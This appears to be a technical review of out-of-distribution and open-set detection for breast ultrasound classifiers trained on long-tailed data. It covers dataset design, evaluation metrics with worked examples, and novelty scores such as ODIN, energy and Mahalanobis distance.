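# Detecting unseen lesion types in ultrasound when the training data are long-tailed

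## The problem: rare and unseen diagnoses in ultrasound

An ultrasound classifier is a neural network that takes an image of a lesion and returns one diagnosis from a fixed list. The list contains the diagnoses its builders had labelled examples of, which are called known or in-distribution (ID) classes. In use, some patients will have a diagnosis that is not on the list, called an unseen class. The safe response in these cases is abstention, where the system withholds its answer and refers the case to a clinician.

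In *TriAug*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a network on eight types of breast lesion, including invasive carcinoma and the common benign tumour fibroadenoma. They held out neuroendocrine carcinoma, a rare cancer, for testing. A network that cannot abstain must give this cancer one of its eight labels. If it chooses "invasive carcinoma", the patient still goes on to cancer care, though under the wrong subtype, but if it chooses "fibroadenoma", she may go home with an untreated cancer.

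Radiologists, too, can mistake a rare cancer for a common benign lesion. *Primary Neuroendocrine Breast Carcinoma in a 13-Year-Old Girl* (Tchaou, Darré and colleagues, 2017) describes a patient in Togo whose mass looked like an atypical fibroadenoma on ultrasound. Her radiologists classified it as BI-RADS 3, which means "probably benign" on the standard reporting scale for breast imaging. She had a biopsy because her parents asked for one, and it led to a diagnosis of neuroendocrine carcinoma. She died of the cancer five months later.

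### What the image shows and where the label comes from

A breast ultrasound image is a grey-scale map of echoes. The probe sends pulses of sound into the tissue, and a lesion that returns few echoes appears dark, or hypoechoic. *A Chain-of-thought Reasoning Breast Ultrasound Dataset Covering All Histopathology Categories* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists the features doctors use to estimate what a lesion is: its margin, echo pattern and any calcifications.

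A histological subtype is a kind of lesion that a pathologist recognises under the microscope from the form and arrangement of the cells. Ultrasound shows only indirect signs of it. For example, neuroendocrine tumours of the breast usually appear as irregular or finely lobed hypoechoic lesions, much like other breast cancers, according to the review *Primary Neuroendocrine Neoplasms of the Breast*.

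The label therefore has to come from a biopsy, and for a rare subtype the type of biopsy matters. Mohamed, Zeidalkilani and colleagues (2024), in *Management of Neuroendocrine Breast Carcinoma (NEBC)*, consider fine needle aspiration inadequate because the cells it extracts resemble those of more common tumours. They call for a core needle biopsy, which removes a small cylinder of tissue, together with immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to stain chosen proteins. In the Togolese case, ordinary microscopy narrowed the diagnosis to lymphoma or undifferentiated carcinoma, and immunohistochemistry done in France was needed to reach a diagnosis.

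Biopsy labels can still be wrong. According to *Primary Neuroendocrine Carcinoma of the Breast*, pathologists misdiagnose up to 30% of neuroendocrine breast carcinomas as ductal or lobular carcinoma when they don't use full immunohistochemistry. A classifier's training data may therefore include some neuroendocrine carcinomas labelled "invasive carcinoma", even when the class is treated as unseen.

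Subtype matters because two malignant tumours can need different drugs. Mohamed and colleagues advise against routinely following the guidelines for other breast cancers. For metastatic disease, they describe the usual first treatment as etoposide plus a platinum drug, a regimen borrowed from small cell lung cancer. Albayrak (2025), in *Case Report*, describes a 31-year-old woman whose tumour had been recorded as ductal carcinoma. She received carboplatin, etoposide and an immunotherapy drug after a new biopsy and a review of her old slides pointed to small cell neuroendocrine carcinoma. The evidence for such choices is thin because no randomised trial has covered these patients. The difference in treatment also seems smaller in early disease. Bailal, Jebrouni and colleagues (2026), in *An Unusual Destination*, report that treatment after surgery largely follows ordinary breast cancer guidelines.

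### Why some diagnoses are missing from the data

A hospital's image collection reflects how often each disease occurs, and some diseases are far more common than others. *Histological types of invasive breast cancer in 830,000 women diagnosed in England* (Probert, Broggio and colleagues, 2025) covers 838,776 cases from 1988 to 2016. Of these, 73.3% were ductal carcinoma of no special type, 10.7% were lobular carcinoma and 2.0% were mucinous carcinoma. Neuroendocrine carcinoma made up 463 cases, about one in 1,800.

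Such data are long-tailed, meaning that a few head classes hold most of the examples and many tail classes hold few. The usual measure is the imbalance ratio, the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. It is about 48 to 1 among the eight known classes in TriAug. The English registry has about 1,330 ductal carcinomas for each neuroendocrine one. A training set's ratio can look fairly mild because the rarest diagnoses are missing from it.

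At the English rate, a hospital that collected 1,000 invasive cancers would find an average of about 0.5 neuroendocrine carcinomas and would have about a 58% chance of finding none. Albayrak found ten among 9,068 breast cancers in one institution's records from 2012 to 2024, which is twice the English rate but still less than one a year. Yu and colleagues conclude that randomly collected datasets inevitably underrepresent rare categories or leave them out. They searched published papers and case collections by name for each of the 99 lesion types they wanted to cover.

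Ye and colleagues put neuroendocrine carcinoma at 2% of breast cancers, about 36 times the registry figure. Changing definitions probably explain much of the gap. *Neuroendocrine Differentiated Breast Cancer Cases* reports an estimate of 2% to 5% under the World Health Organization's 2003 classification, but less than 0.1% in the American SEER cancer registry for 2003 to 2009. The WHO revised its criteria in 2012 and 2019. Registries may also undercount, since pathologists do not routinely test breast cancers for neuroendocrine markers.

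The frequency ranking of the classes also varies between sites, so a head class at one site can be a tail class at another. Lobular carcinoma ranked second in England with 10.7% of cases, but made up 1.9% in *Retrospective study of hospitalized breast cancer patients in a Zhuhai-based hospital*, which covers more than twenty years at one Chinese hospital. Both sets of figures come from cancer patients, so they provide little information about the benign lesions that an ultrasound clinic also sees.

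### From image to probability

The main body of the network (in TriAug a ResNet50, a standard image network of 50 layers) turns the image into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it. A final layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each known class from the embedding. A function called softmax then converts the eight logits z₁ to z₈ into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(z₈)]

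The denominator is the sum of the numerators for all eight known classes, so the eight probabilities add up to 1 for any input. No term stands for "none of these". Even for a photograph of a shoe, the largest probability would be at least 1/8. Ordinary training doesn't push unfamiliar images towards equal probabilities, because it only rewards a high probability for the correct known class.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. If the logit for invasive carcinoma is 4 and the other seven are 0, softmax gives invasive carcinoma a probability of 54.6/61.6, or 89%. Subtracting 6 from every logit leaves all eight low, at −2 for invasive carcinoma and −6 for the others, but the probability of invasive carcinoma is still 89%. A system therefore needs a novelty score, a number computed for each image and compared with a threshold to decide whether to flag the image as unseen. Several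 such scores use the logits or the embedding directly.

### Unseen, rare, shifted or merely hard

A doubtful output can have several causes, and it is easy to take one for another.

When a lesion belongs to an unseen class, none of the eight known labels is correct, so the case has to go to a clinician. The technical name for this is semantic shift, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines as the appearance of labels that do not overlap with the training labels.

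A tail class is one of the labels the network can give, but the network has had few examples to learn it from. Benign phyllodes tumour, a known class in TriAug that is much rarer than fibroadenoma, is a likely case. The system should give the correct label for a tail class, perhaps with low confidence. More training examples of the class would help directly.

Scanner shift is a change in image appearance caused by the equipment, settings, operator or site. For example, a fibroadenoma may look different on an unfamiliar machine, but its diagnosis is the same. This is a form of covariate shift, in which the distribution of images P(x) changes while the relation of label to image, P(y|x), stays the same. Adjusting the image or training on images from more machines may correct for it.

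Finally, an image can be hard to classify even when the diagnosis is common and the scanner is familiar, for example when a fibroadenoma has an irregular outline. The model's probabilities then tend to split between two known labels. This split reflects uncertainty about which label applies and is not evidence that the diagnosis was absent from the training data.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a different distribution than the training data, whether because its class is unseen or because the scanner differs. Both can occur together. If all the rare lesions in a test set came from another hospital, a detector could score well by picking up differences between scanners rather than between lesions. Ye and colleagues state that they did not examine the effect of such domain shift. *MARVEL* (Anudeep and Sundaresan, 2026) calls small shifts within the same kind of imaging near-OOD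 and inputs such as non-medical photographs far-OOD. An unseen breast subtype is near-OOD, so a detector that reliably rejects photographs may still accept it. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) mentions denoising a detected input, discarding it and retraining the model as possible responses.

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) defines open-set recognition as a task that requires a classifier to label known classes accurately and detect unseen ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection usually means the same task, but the term also covers a wider range of problems. On benchmarks of everyday photographs, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) found that methods that did well at one tended to do well at the other.

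### Measuring the two tasks

Labelling known lesions and flagging unseen ones need separate metrics. A made-up test set of 25 images contains 16 fibroadenomas and 4 phyllodes tumours, both known classes, and 5 neuroendocrine carcinomas, an unseen class. The classifier labels 15 fibroadenomas correctly and calls the other one a phyllodes tumour. It labels one phyllodes tumour correctly and calls the other three fibroadenomas.

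Each image also gets a novelty score. Fifteen known images score 0.20 or less, four score between 0.40 and 0.50, and one scores 0.90. The five unseen images score 0.30, 0.35, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.95.

| Measure | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (phyllodes) | Share of "phyllodes" answers that are correct | 1 of 2 = 50% |
| Recall (phyllodes) | Share of phyllodes tumours that get the right label | 1 of 4 = 25% |
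| F1 (phyllodes) | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.50 × 0.25 / 0.75 = 33% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average recall over the known classes | (15/16 + 1/4) / 2 = 59% |
| AUROC | Probability that a random unseen image scores higher than a random known one; 50% is chance | 88 of 100 pairs = 88% |
| FPR95 | Share of unseen images accepted as known when the threshold accepts 95% of known images; lower is better | 2 of 5 = 40% |

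Accuracy on the known images is 16 of 20, or 80%. A classifier that labeled every image "fibroadenoma" would also reach 80%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. This is why work on long-tailed data reports F1 or balanced accuracy. AUROC compares each of the 20 known images with each of the 5 unseen ones, and the unseen image has the higher score in 88 of the 100 pairs. FPR95 uses the threshold that accepts 95% of the known images. Here that threshold is 0.50, which accepts 19 of the 20 known images and also 2 of the 5 unseen ones, with scores of 0.30 and 0.35.

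Papers differ on which group counts as positive. The definition of FPR95 above treats known images as positive, as Ye and colleagues do, so a "false positive" is an unseen lesion that the system accepts. If unseen images are positive instead, the threshold must flag at least 95% of them, which here means all five. A threshold low enough to do this, below 0.30, also wrongly flags 5 of the 20 known images, so FPR95 is 25% instead of 40%. AUROC is 88% under either convention, provided that the direction of the score is reversed when the positive group changes. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) depends on the choice, and Ye and colleagues report it both ways, at 72.57% with known images as positive and 81.34% with unseen ones. The direction of the score also needs checking, since the rule in *ImageNet-OOD* accepts an image when its score is high.

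By these measures, the problem is far from solved. The full TriAug system reached an F1 of 42.12% on the eight known classes and an FPR95 of 61.54%, which means that about six in ten unseen lesions would pass as known at the threshold that accepts 95% of known lesions.

### Why rare classes look like unseen ones

Suppose the known image at 0.90 in the example is a phyllodes tumour. The threshold rejects only 5% of known images overall, but it rejects a quarter of the phyllodes tumours and none of the fibroadenomas. The central difficulty with long-tailed data is that a model tends to treat a class with few training examples like one it has never seen.

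In *Partial and Asymmetric Contrastive Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how long-tailed training data affect out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in everyday photographs. They trained the same network on CIFAR10, a balanced set of ten classes such as airplanes and horses, and on a long-tailed version with an imbalance ratio of 100. When they used the largest softmax probability as the detection score, average AUROC over six OOD test sets fell from 85.86% to 72.28%, and FPR95 rose from 52.52% to 66.07%. Five other detection methods also got worse, including recent ones that train on extra outlier images.

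To look for the cause of the drop, Wang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a network trained with outlier images. Head classes such as airplane were well separated from the OOD images, while tail classes such as horse and ship overlapped heavily with them. Their explanation is that a class with few training examples gets low-confidence predictions, as an unseen class does. The plot supports this but does not show how much of the drop the overlap accounts for. The long-tailed training set also contains fewer images in total, which could by itself explain part of the drop.

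Anudeep and Sundaresan describe the same confusion in medical imaging, where detectors flag rare known cases as OOD and accept OOD cases as known. They add that measuring distance between embeddings does not avoid this, because a tail class has only a few, scattered embeddings, which make the distances unstable. Their experiments use skin, retina and histopathology images. The direct evidence for breast ultrasound is weaker, since TriAug reports detection results for all known classes together and does not show how many of the false flags fall on the rare ones.

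Changing the threshold cannot remove the overlap between rare known lesions and unseen ones. A stricter threshold flags more of the rare known lesions as unseen, and a looser one misses more of the unseen lesions.

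## Dividing the diagnoses into known and unseen classes

Developers cannot test a detector on diagnoses they have never collected, so they treat some of the diagnoses they have as missing. They count the patients with each diagnosis, choose the known classes that the network will learn, and hold out the rest as unseen. They then divide the patients in the known classes into training, validation and test sets. They use the held-out lesions only in the final test.

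### Train on it, merge it or hold it out

Common diagnoses such as fibroadenoma belong among the known classes. A diagnosis with a few dozen cases or fewer is harder to place. The developer can train on it, merge it with a related diagnosis or hold it out as an unseen class.

A network can only name a class it was trained on. Yu and colleagues lean towards training on rare classes, and present BUS-CoT, their dataset of 99 lesion types, as an opportunity to build systems with no OOD problem for histology. But a network may not learn a class from a handful of examples. *Subtyping Breast Lesions via Generative Augmentation based Long-tailed Recognition in Ultrasound* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training methods on eight breast subtypes. Accuracy on the rarest subtypes ranged from 0% to 39%, and the method that reached 39% had an overall accuracy of 55%, compared with 70% for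 the baseline.

*MammoExpert* (2026), a mammography paper, makes the more optimistic claim that its model's performance is meaningful even for subtypes with 5–10 cases. That is too few cases to establish this, since four correct answers out of five would be compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between 28% and 99%.

Merging diagnoses gives the network more examples per class. A developer could, for example, add mucinous and neuroendocrine carcinoma to invasive carcinoma. This does little harm if every patient with a suspected cancer has a biopsy anyway, because the pathologist can then identify the subtype. Merging a malignant type with a benign one would be dangerous, because the clinician could no longer tell from the network's output whether to suspect cancer. Merging types that look very different may also weaken detection, because their embeddings spread over a wide region, and an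 unseen lesion that falls there will appear to belong to the known class.

The most extreme merging leaves only two classes, benign and malignant. Much more data is available with these two labels. For example, *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) pools 20 datasets with 18,660 images from 9,941 patients.

Holding a class out of training provides cases for testing the detector and avoids training the network on a label it can hardly learn. But the network can then never name that diagnosis, so patients who have it depend entirely on the detector flagging their images. Ye and colleagues prefer to hold out subtypes with very few or no samples, because they expect a classifier forced to label them to be over-confident. A developer could instead use the rare classes as training outliers, but those cases could then no longer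 test the response to something unseen. If the developer later trains a final model on the held-out classes, the published detection results would describe the earlier model, and the final one would not have been tested on those diagnoses as unseen.

### Treating rare conditions as out-of-distribution

In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation for detection of long-tailed and unseen conditions*, Rezaei, Näppi and colleagues (2023) deliberately define the detection of infrequent samples from long-tailed categories as an out-of-distribution problem, even though the training data contain some examples of those categories. They reason that a network is less certain about rare classes, so a good uncertainty estimate should identify both rare and unseen conditions.

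To estimate uncertainty, the method multiplies the network's weights by random noise, runs the same image through several of the resulting versions and measures how much the outputs vary. The average output is the prediction, and the variance is the main part of the uncertainty. The uncertainty formula also includes the inverse of class frequency, so rare classes get a higher uncertainty partly because of the formula itself. The method combines this with an ensemble in which one network generates predictions and three others evaluate them during training.

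Rezaei and colleagues tested the idea on a change in population and equipment, not on an unseen disease. They trained on retinal photographs of healthy people and people with glaucoma, then used a second glaucoma dataset, from other patients and other equipment, as the OOD set. The best AUROC was 79.43%, compared with 68.42% for a single network and 78.06% for an ordinary ensemble. The degree of imbalance is unclear because the paper gives a ratio of 1:30 for the training dataset, but its counts of 956 glaucoma patients and 1,401 healthy people give about 1:1.5.

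Whether to treat rare conditions as OOD depends partly on what the clinic does with a flag. If a clinician will review every rare lesion anyway, the system loses little by flagging them all. But if the network could have labelled some of these lesions correctly, flagging them all loses those correct labels. The flag also becomes harder to interpret, because it no longer means that the diagnosis is missing from the list.

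### Separating patients and protecting the test

Hospitals often store several images of one lesion. Chen and colleagues had 5,622 images from 2,811 patients, an average of two each. If a developer divided such images at random in the ratio 7:1:2, about 70% of the test images would have another image from the same patient in the training set. The network could then do well by recognising a lesion it had already seen. Splitting by patient avoids this because it puts all of a patient's images in the same set.

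The rule must also cover the held-out classes. For example, a woman may have both a fibroadenoma, which is a known class, and a cyst, which is held out. If her fibroadenoma is in the training set, the training images already include her breast tissue and probably reflect the scanner settings used for her examination. Her cyst may then resemble the training data more than a new patient's cyst would. The safest course is to put all images from every patient with a held-out lesion in the test set.

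Duplicate images can undermine even a careful split. Pawłowska, Ćwierz-Pieńkowska and colleagues (2024), in *Curated benchmark dataset for ultrasound based breast lesion analysis*, report that more than 40% of the 780 images in BUSI, a widely used public dataset, have significant defects, including duplicated images, some with conflicting labels. Developers should therefore search for near-identical images before splitting the data.

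The held-out classes need to be kept out of tuning as well as training. If a developer tries five novelty scores on the held-out lesions and keeps the best, the result will be too optimistic because the same lesions were used to choose the score and to test it. The same applies to using those lesions to decide when to stop training or where to set the threshold, and to pretraining the network on unlabelled images from the whole archive, which includes them. A developer who needs unseen lesions for tuning can hold out two groups of diagnoses, one for tuning and the other only for the final test.

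Ye and colleagues state that their held-out set was available only during testing. They set one parameter of their novelty score "empirically" but do not say which data they used.

### The TriAug dataset

The dataset is from the research group's own collection and contains 4,645 cases covering 13 histological types of breast lesion. Every label comes from a biopsy.

| Role | Diagnoses | Cases |
|---|---|---|
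| Known (8) | Fibroadenoma, fibrocystic breast disease, intraductal papilloma, sclerosing adenosis, mastitis, benign phyllodes tumour, invasive carcinoma, ductal carcinoma in situ | 3,905 |
| Unseen (5) | Cysts, hamartoma, neuroendocrine carcinoma, atypical hyperplasia, intracystic papillary carcinoma | 740 |

Ye and colleagues split each known class by patient into training, validation and test sets in the ratio 7:1:2, so the test set contained about 781 known cases and 740 unseen ones. Unseen diagnoses would be far less common in a clinic. The proportion of unseen cases affects AUPR but not AUROC or FPR95.

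The paper gives a maximum imbalance ratio of 47.975:1 but no class sizes. The sizes of the largest and smallest known classes can be inferred from the ratio. It is exactly 1,919 divided by 40, and no other pair of whole numbers has a ratio that rounds to 47.975 and leaves enough of the 3,905 cases for six classes of intermediate size. If the ratio describes the full set, the smallest known class has 40 cases, with about 28 for training, 4 for validation and 8 for testing. If it describes only the training set, that class has about 57 cases in total, with about 11 for testing.

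Later results from Chen and colleagues, who belong to the same group, suggest similar numbers. Their dataset has the same ratio to two decimal places. Averaging the accuracies on two classes with 16 and 14 test images, or about eight and seven patients, gives most of the values they report for the rarest subtypes. This is also an inference, since they do not list the class sizes.

### How little eight cases can show

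Suppose the network labels four of the eight test cases correctly. Its measured recall is 50%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from about 16% to 84%. The lower end is the true recall at which four or more correct answers would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the one at which four or fewer would be equally unlikely. For the largest class, with about 384 test cases, the interval for a measured recall of 50% would be about 45% to 55%.

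Small classes also make the average recall unstable. If a class has eight cases, one more correct answer raises its recall by 12.5 percentage points and the average recall over eight classes by 1.6 points, so a single case can account for a difference of a point or two between two methods. If a class has only four validation cases, each one changes its recall by 25 points, which makes validation recall a poor guide for choosing a model for that class.

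Cross-validation makes better use of the data. The developer divides the patients into five parts and trains five models, testing each on the part left out of its training, so that each of the 40 cases is tested once. If 20 of the 40 are correct, the interval narrows to about 34% to 66%. This interval is still wide, and its calculation treats the five models as one, but it is much more informative than the interval from a single test on eight cases.

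### One AUROC for five different diagnoses

The five held-out classes are not all rare. Ye and colleagues chose the eight most frequent classes "besides the cysts" as known, which implies that cysts were common enough to qualify. A simple cyst usually appears as a smooth black shape because the fluid inside it returns almost no echoes. A detector might flag cysts easily and still miss neuroendocrine carcinoma.

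The pooled AUROC cannot reveal this. It compares every unseen case with the same known cases, so one can group the pairs by unseen class. If class i has nᵢ cases and an AUROC of Aᵢ, then:

pooled AUROC = (n₁A₁ + n₂A₂ + … + n₅A₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₅)

Large classes therefore dominate the pooled AUROC. Suppose, hypothetically, that 500 of the 740 unseen cases were cysts with an AUROC of 90%, and the other 240 had an AUROC of 53%, barely better than chance. The pooled AUROC would be (500 × 90 + 240 × 53) / 740 = 78%, close to TriAug's reported 78.06%. A system with an AUROC of 78% on each of the five classes would have the same pooled AUROC, but the two systems would perform very differently for a patient with a rare cancer.

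Cysts may make up more of the test set than in this example. If the known classes are the eight most frequent apart from cysts, none of the other four held-out classes can be larger than the smallest known class. With at most 40 cases each, those four would total at most 160, leaving at least 580 cysts. With at most 57 each, they would total at most 228, leaving at least 512 cysts. With 580 cysts, an AUROC of 85% on cysts and 53% on the other four classes would again give about 78% overall.

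FPR95 is a weighted average in the same way, because one threshold, set on the known cases, applies to every unseen class. TriAug's FPR95 of 61.54% means the system flagged about 285 of the 740 unseen cases. The set has more than 500 cysts, so all 285 could have been cysts.

There are also reasons to doubt that these cysts were easy. Doctors can often diagnose a cyst from imaging alone, so the ones they biopsy are likely to be atypical. Doctors diagnosed all 970 cysts in a Japanese mammography dataset clinically, without biopsy, according to *Development of a deep learning-based automated diagnostic system (DLADS)*. In Pawłowska and colleagues' ultrasound dataset, radiologists chose "complex cyst" 27 times and "simple cyst" only four times. Fibrocystic breast disease, one of TriAug's known classes, often includes cysts, which could make a held-out cyst look familiar.

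Only separate results for each held-out class can settle the question, and Ye and colleagues report none. Each result needs its own confidence interval. For a class of ten cases with an AUROC of 78%, a common approximation gives a 95% interval of about 17 percentage points on either side. A developer can also report the plain average of the five AUROCs, which gives a rare cancer the same weight as cysts. In the example with 500 cysts, this average would be 60% if each of the other four classes had an AUROC of 53%.

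### Rebuilding the setting with public data

The TriAug images are an in-house collection, so other researchers need a substitute. The most promising is BUS-CoT, which has 10,019 lesions from 4,838 patients. Yu and colleagues list ten subtypes by name and put the remaining lesions into three broad groups. The last column of the table gives a suggested division into known and unseen classes, which does not come from their paper.

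| Class in BUS-CoT | Lesions | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fibroadenoma | 1,047 | Known |
| Invasive ductal carcinoma | 896 | Known |
| Invasive lobular carcinoma | 75 | Known |
| Phyllodes tumour | 74 | Known |
| Intraductal papilloma | 72 | Known |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 72 | Known |
| Mucinous carcinoma | 64 | Unseen |
| Atypical ductal hyperplasia | 62 | Unseen |
| Paget disease of the breast | 57 | Unseen |
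| Radial scar | 56 | Unseen |
| Other benign | 3,545 | Only if the record names a subtype |
| Other malignant | 3,650 | Only if the record names a subtype |
| Others | 349 | Only if the record names a subtype |

This division gives 2,236 known lesions and 239 unseen ones. The four unseen classes are similar in size, so none can dominate a pooled AUROC. With about 60 cases per class, an AUROC of 78% for a single class would have a margin of error of about 7 points. The imbalance ratio is only 14.5 to 1, but a developer could bring the training ratio close to TriAug's by keeping about 15 training cases of one tail class. The result depends on which classes are held out, so the experiment would be worth repeating with other choices, such as holding out lobular carcinoma and training on mucinous carcinoma.

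The broad groups "other benign" and "other malignant" together hold 7,195 lesions, or 72% of the dataset. If the 89 unnamed types were all rarer than the named ones, they could account for at most about 5,000 of these. Either some unnamed types are fairly common, or many of the lesions have no specific subtype label. An "other malignant" lesion without a subtype could be an ordinary ductal carcinoma. If it were used as an unseen case, a detector that correctly recognised it as a known type would be marked wrong.

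Label quality varies with the source. Yu and colleagues drew on open datasets that had biopsy results or clear subtype annotations, as well as papers and case collections. Six senior radiologists annotated the images, and an independent team of physicians reviewed their work. This process supports the descriptions of visible features, but the subtype labels still depend on the original source. Rare types probably come more often from published case reports and common ones from hospital datasets, so a detector could learn to distinguish the sources. The image count is also inconsistent, with 11,439 in one place and 10,897 in another.

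BUS-CoT comes with a patient-level 8:2 split into training and test sets, which its paper uses to classify lesions as benign or malignant. To detect unseen subtypes, a developer has to remove the held-out classes from the training set and reserve some patients for validation. The dataset also has an augmented version that imitates 18 types of device, and each altered copy has to stay in the same set as its original.

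Public datasets overlap, which limits the choice of an external test set. *UltrasoundAgents* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used BUS-CoT's annotations and splits for images from the older datasets BUSI, BUDIAT and BUS-BRA, so testing on any of these after training on BUS-CoT could reuse training images. The paper treated BrEaST (Pawłowska and colleagues) as independent. BrEaST contains 256 patients and 33 histological diagnoses, most commonly invasive carcinoma of no special type (66 cases) and fibroadenoma (30). At least 13 diagnoses, including metaplastic carcinoma and lymphoma, have a single case. BrEaST can be used to examine how a system responds to individual rare lesions, but it has too few cases to support an AUROC for each rare diagnosis.

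Most other recent breast ultrasound datasets lack the labels this task needs. *BUS-UCLM* (Vallez, Bueno and colleagues, 2025) has 683 images from 38 patients, labelled benign, malignant or normal. *BUSI_WHU* has 927 images of benign and malignant lesions. *BUS-BRA* (2023) covers 1,064 patients with biopsy-proven tumours, and its description mentions BI-RADS categories and tumour outlines. *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift* combines BUSI, BUS-UCLM, BUS-BRA and BrEaST and splits the data by patient, but its main task is also to distinguish benign from malignant lesions.

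Ovarian ultrasound data have a similar long tail. *Res-ECA-UNet++* uses 350 images of 12 tumour types, ranging from 219 images of serous carcinoma to 5 of yolk sac tumour, a ratio of about 44 to 1. The paper uses the images to train a model that outlines tumours, so the subtype labels are still available for a detection study. Seven of the 12 types have fewer than 15 images each, so a developer would have to pool several of them to form an unseen group of useful size.

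## Scoring how unfamiliar an image is

A trained classifier already computes everything that a basic novelty score needs. Maximum softmax probability, ODIN and energy use the logits, so they need a classifier trained on the known diagnoses. Mahalanobis distance and nearest-neighbour distance use the embedding, so a developer can also try them on an encoder without a classification layer, such as one pretrained on unlabelled ultrasound images. In the formulas below, a higher score means a less familiar image, though many papers use the opposite sign.

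### Scores from the logits

The simplest score uses the largest softmax probability:

novelty = 1 − max p(c)

The system scores how unfamiliar an image is by applying softmax to the eight logits and subtracting the largest probability from 1. This assumes that a network will divide its probability among several labels when none of them fits well. An image whose largest probability is 0.89 scores 0.11.

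Long-tailed training data distort this score because the network also learns how common each class is. Suppose the most common known class is 48 times as common as the rarest, and an image from the rarest class looks ten times as typical of that class as of the most common one. If the network has learned both facts and gives the other six classes negligible probability, it gives the rarest class a probability of 10/(10 + 48) = 17% and the most common class 83%. The image gets the wrong label and a fairly low novelty score. If the image looks 48 times as typical of the rarest class, the two probabilities are equal and the novelty score rises to 0.50, although the image is a good example of a known class. The rarest class reaches a probability of 98% only when the image looks about 2,350 times as typical of it.

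Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, proposed ODIN, which adds a temperature T to softmax and makes a small change to the image x:

p_T(c) = exp(z_c/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(z₈/T)]

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log max p_T(c))

novelty = 1 − max p_T(c), computed on x′

The system first runs the original image through the network and finds the largest p_T(c). It then works backwards through the network to find whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise that probability, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction. Finally, it runs the changed image x′ through the network and computes the score. The shift tends to raise the probability more for known images than for OOD ones, which widens the gap between their scores.

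The temperature addresses a different weakness. Ordinary softmax gives nearly the same probability for strong evidence as for very strong evidence. If seven logits are 0, a winning logit of 10 gives a probability of 99.97% and a winning logit of 20 gives more than 99.9999%. At T = 1,000, the largest probability is close to 1/8 in both cases, but the small amount by which it exceeds 1/8 is roughly proportional to the gap between the largest logit and the average logit. That gap is 8.75 in the first case and 17.5 in the second.

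In one test on small everyday photographs, ODIN reduced FPR95 from 34.7% to 4.3%. Liang and colleagues tuned T and ε on 1,000 images from each OOD dataset, although they report that the choice of tuning images seemed to matter little. To do the same for unseen lesions, a developer would need to hold out a separate group of diagnoses for tuning. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) describes a variant that selects ε without OOD images.

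Energy sums the evidence for all the known classes:

energy = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₈)]

The system computes energy by exponentiating the logits, adding them up, taking the natural logarithm and reversing the sign. Unlike the softmax probabilities, energy depends on the overall level of the logits. In the earlier example, subtracting 6 from every logit leaves the largest probability at 89% but raises the energy from −log 61.6 = −4.1 to 1.9. Ordinary training does not fix this level, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Energy is therefore useful only to the extent that the network happens to produce larger logits for familiar images.

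A long tail affects ODIN and energy scores in much the same way. In an ideally trained network, each logit includes the logarithm of the class frequency. The most common class is 48 times as frequent as the rarest, so with equally strong visual evidence, the winning logit is about 3.9 (ln 48) lower for an image from the rarest class. The lower logit raises both novelty scores, so a single threshold flags images from the rarest class more often. Logit adjustment during training can reduce this offset.

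### Distances between embeddings

Mahalanobis distance measures how far an embedding e lies from the nearest class average, taking into account how much the training embeddings vary:

novelty = min over c of (e − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (e − μ_c)

μ_c is the average training embedding of class c, and V is the covariance matrix, which describes how the training embeddings vary around their class averages. The developer computes both once, after training. For each new image, the system computes the distance to each of the eight class averages and keeps the smallest. Multiplying by the inverse of V gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training embeddings vary little.

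V is hard to estimate. A ResNet50 embedding has 2,048 numbers, so V has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and TriAug has only about 2,730 training cases for estimating them. If each class had its own matrix, the smallest class's matrix would be impossible to invert, because 28 cases can vary in at most 27 directions around their average. Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023), in *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, warn of the same numerical problem and reduce the number of dimensions before computing the distance. Sharing one matrix among the classes helps, but the largest class, with roughly half the training cases, then influences it most. If a tail class varies in different directions from the largest class, its ordinary members will have large distances.

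The average of a tail class is also uncertain. Suppose the embeddings follow a normal distribution that uses all 2,048 dimensions, and V is known exactly. The error in an average of 28 cases then adds about 2,048/28 = 73 to the expected score of a new image from that class. For a class with 1,343 training cases, it adds about 1.5. Scores within a class have a standard deviation of about 64, so the error alone would raise a typical tail image's score by more than one standard deviation. The real effect is probably smaller, since embeddings usually vary mainly in far fewer directions.

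Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoid estimating averages and covariances by comparing the new image directly with the training images:

u = e / ‖e‖

novelty = the k-th smallest of ‖u − u₁‖, ‖u − u₂‖, …, ‖u − uₙ‖

The developer computes the n training embeddings once, normalises them by scaling each to length 1, and stores them. The system normalises the new embedding in the same way, measures its distance to every stored one, and takes the k-th smallest distance. Known images tend to have longer embeddings than OOD images, so without normalisation two known images can be far apart just because both embeddings are long. In an experiment on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, normalisation lowered FPR95 by about 61 percentage points.

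Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of a class, but it does require enough nearby examples. Tail classes have few training images, so the k-th nearest neighbour of an ordinary tail image may be far away. If k exceeds the number of training images in the class, some of the k nearest neighbours must come from other classes.

### High confidence far from the training data

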